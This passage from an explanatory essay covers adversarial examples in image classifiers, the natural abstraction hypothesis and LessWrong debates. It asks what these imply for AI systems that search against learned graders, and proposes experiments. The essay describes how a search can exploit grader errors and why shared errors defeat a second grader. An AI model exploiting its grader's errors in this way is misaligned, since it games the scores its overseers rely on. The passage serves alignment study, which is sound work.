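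A review of the evidence on the forum LessWrong describes the 2019 paper as a blow to the hypothesis "on the surface" but not a significant challenge. It argues that the geometry of the training data leads the classifier to misidentify the differences between classes that matter to people. It notes that in Ilyas and colleagues' model of two Gaussian clouds, adversarial training rotates the decision boundary to a more natural angle.

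The review attributes the failure to a "valley of confused abstractions", an idea based on a graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. On this account, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and models near human level become understandable again. If adversarial examples result from these confused concepts, they should fade as models improve. But the review also supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that training has to include human priors, and it questions whether more data of the same kind would be enough. If so, a stronger model trained on the same photographs could still rely on confused concepts.

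Defenders of the hypothesis also answer that people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world, while classifiers learn from still pictures. Wentworth added that we should expect convolutional networks to favour repeating patterns such as texture, because they apply the same small filters across the whole image. In the comments on Davis's post, one reader objected that the preference for fine detail does not persist at scale, citing a very large vision transformer with a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. Another commenter wondered whether scale had caused the improvement or whether developers had aimed for it. The first reader conceded that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" in such models.

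The definition of an abstraction may not exclude non-robust features. For example, the average of 10,000 weak coordinates is a short summary that predicts the label and survives heavy random noise, failing only when someone shifts all the coordinates together. Many learners could converge on this average even if people couldn't see it.

The image evidence fits only a limited form of convergence, mainly among supervised networks, and is not about human values. Wentworth thought it at least 85% likely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less certain about values themselves.

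### How the conclusion depends on the explanation

If the exploited patterns are real features, the target was underspecified, and more examples of the same kind would not teach the network to ignore those patterns. Developers would need a different objective, or data in which the texture does not predict the frog.

This reading also makes the outcome more predictable. In a later online exchange, Davis used the 2019 result to criticise the argument that nobody can know which network will come out of training, because so many different ones could pass the same tests. If hidden regularities in the data determine what networks learn, separate training runs should give similar results, even if nobody intended them. The other participant replied that developers who cannot see those regularities will still get something they did not want. Both can be right, but researchers could at least discover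 a shared proxy in a smaller model first.

If adversarial examples are bugs, learning was imperfect and the target may have been fine. A search could still exploit the errors, but better training might remove many of them, and a second grader might catch many. Suppose two graders each make one error in 10,000, independently, and the system accepts only plans that both rate highly. In a search over 10,000 plans, the chance of finding one that fools both is about 0.01%. If the graders share all their errors, the chance is 63%, the same as with one grader. Nakkiran's perturbations rarely transferred between models, while those from ordinary PGD often did, so graders' errors could be independent or shared. These figures assume that plans are drawn at random, and a system that searched against both graders at once would fool them more often.

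Go programs trained mainly by self-play complicate the distinction. A commenter on Davis's post asked why these programs are vulnerable if adversarial examples come from a gap between the test and what people wanted. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the objective has no such gap. The failures could be bugs, but they could also come from patterns that predict a win in self-play positions and fail in others.

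If adversarial examples result from geometry, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries, the training data may leave the network's behaviour undetermined in some directions, and the network need not be using a proxy in any useful sense. A search that moves in such a direction will get scores that the data did little to constrain, and some may be high. Labels for unusual inputs would help, as would a grader that gives low scores to unfamiliar inputs.

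### Whether adversarial training only patches symptoms

A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training teaches a network to give less weight to particular features without fixing the underlying problem. When an image's fine detail points to one class and its overall shape to another, an ordinary network may still give a confident answer. A better learner would presumably be less certain.

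Researchers could instead drop the assumption that nearby inputs share a label and ask people to judge arbitrary situations directly. That would be slow and expensive, and experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own.

Another commenter doubted that nearby inputs share a label in the cases that matter. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds, so there may be no smooth boundary between profitable and unprofitable plans. Davis answered that some function from plans to profits exists, and that the worry is about constructed plans on which a learned approximation of it fails. His answer doesn't resolve the practical difficulty, because nobody has a simple rule for labelling altered plans.

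### Tests on systems that search

To test the argument about search, researchers could use a simulated environment that computes the real outcome of every plan. They would train a grader until it was nearly always right on ordinary plans, then let a system search against it with increasing effort. If real outcomes got worse as the grader's scores rose, that would directly support the argument. If outcomes kept improving or levelled off, the grader's errors would be harmless.

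A version of the shifted-label experiment could then show whether the search had exploited proxies. Researchers would alter bad plans until the grader approved them and label them "good", and alter good plans until it rejected them and label them "bad". They would train a new grader, with a different design, only on these plans and test it on ordinary ones. Accuracy well above chance would suggest that the search had used patterns that do predict good outcomes. Accuracy below chance would point to bugs, or to patterns too weak for the new grader to prefer.

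Testing Turner's claim would require comparing two systems with the same ability to plan. One would maximise the grader's score, and the other would follow his proposal for diamonds, in which developers reward a pretrained model for actually collecting them. If only the first system's outcomes collapsed as planning increased, the weakness would be in the use of a grader, but if both collapsed, it would be in the concepts the systems had learned.
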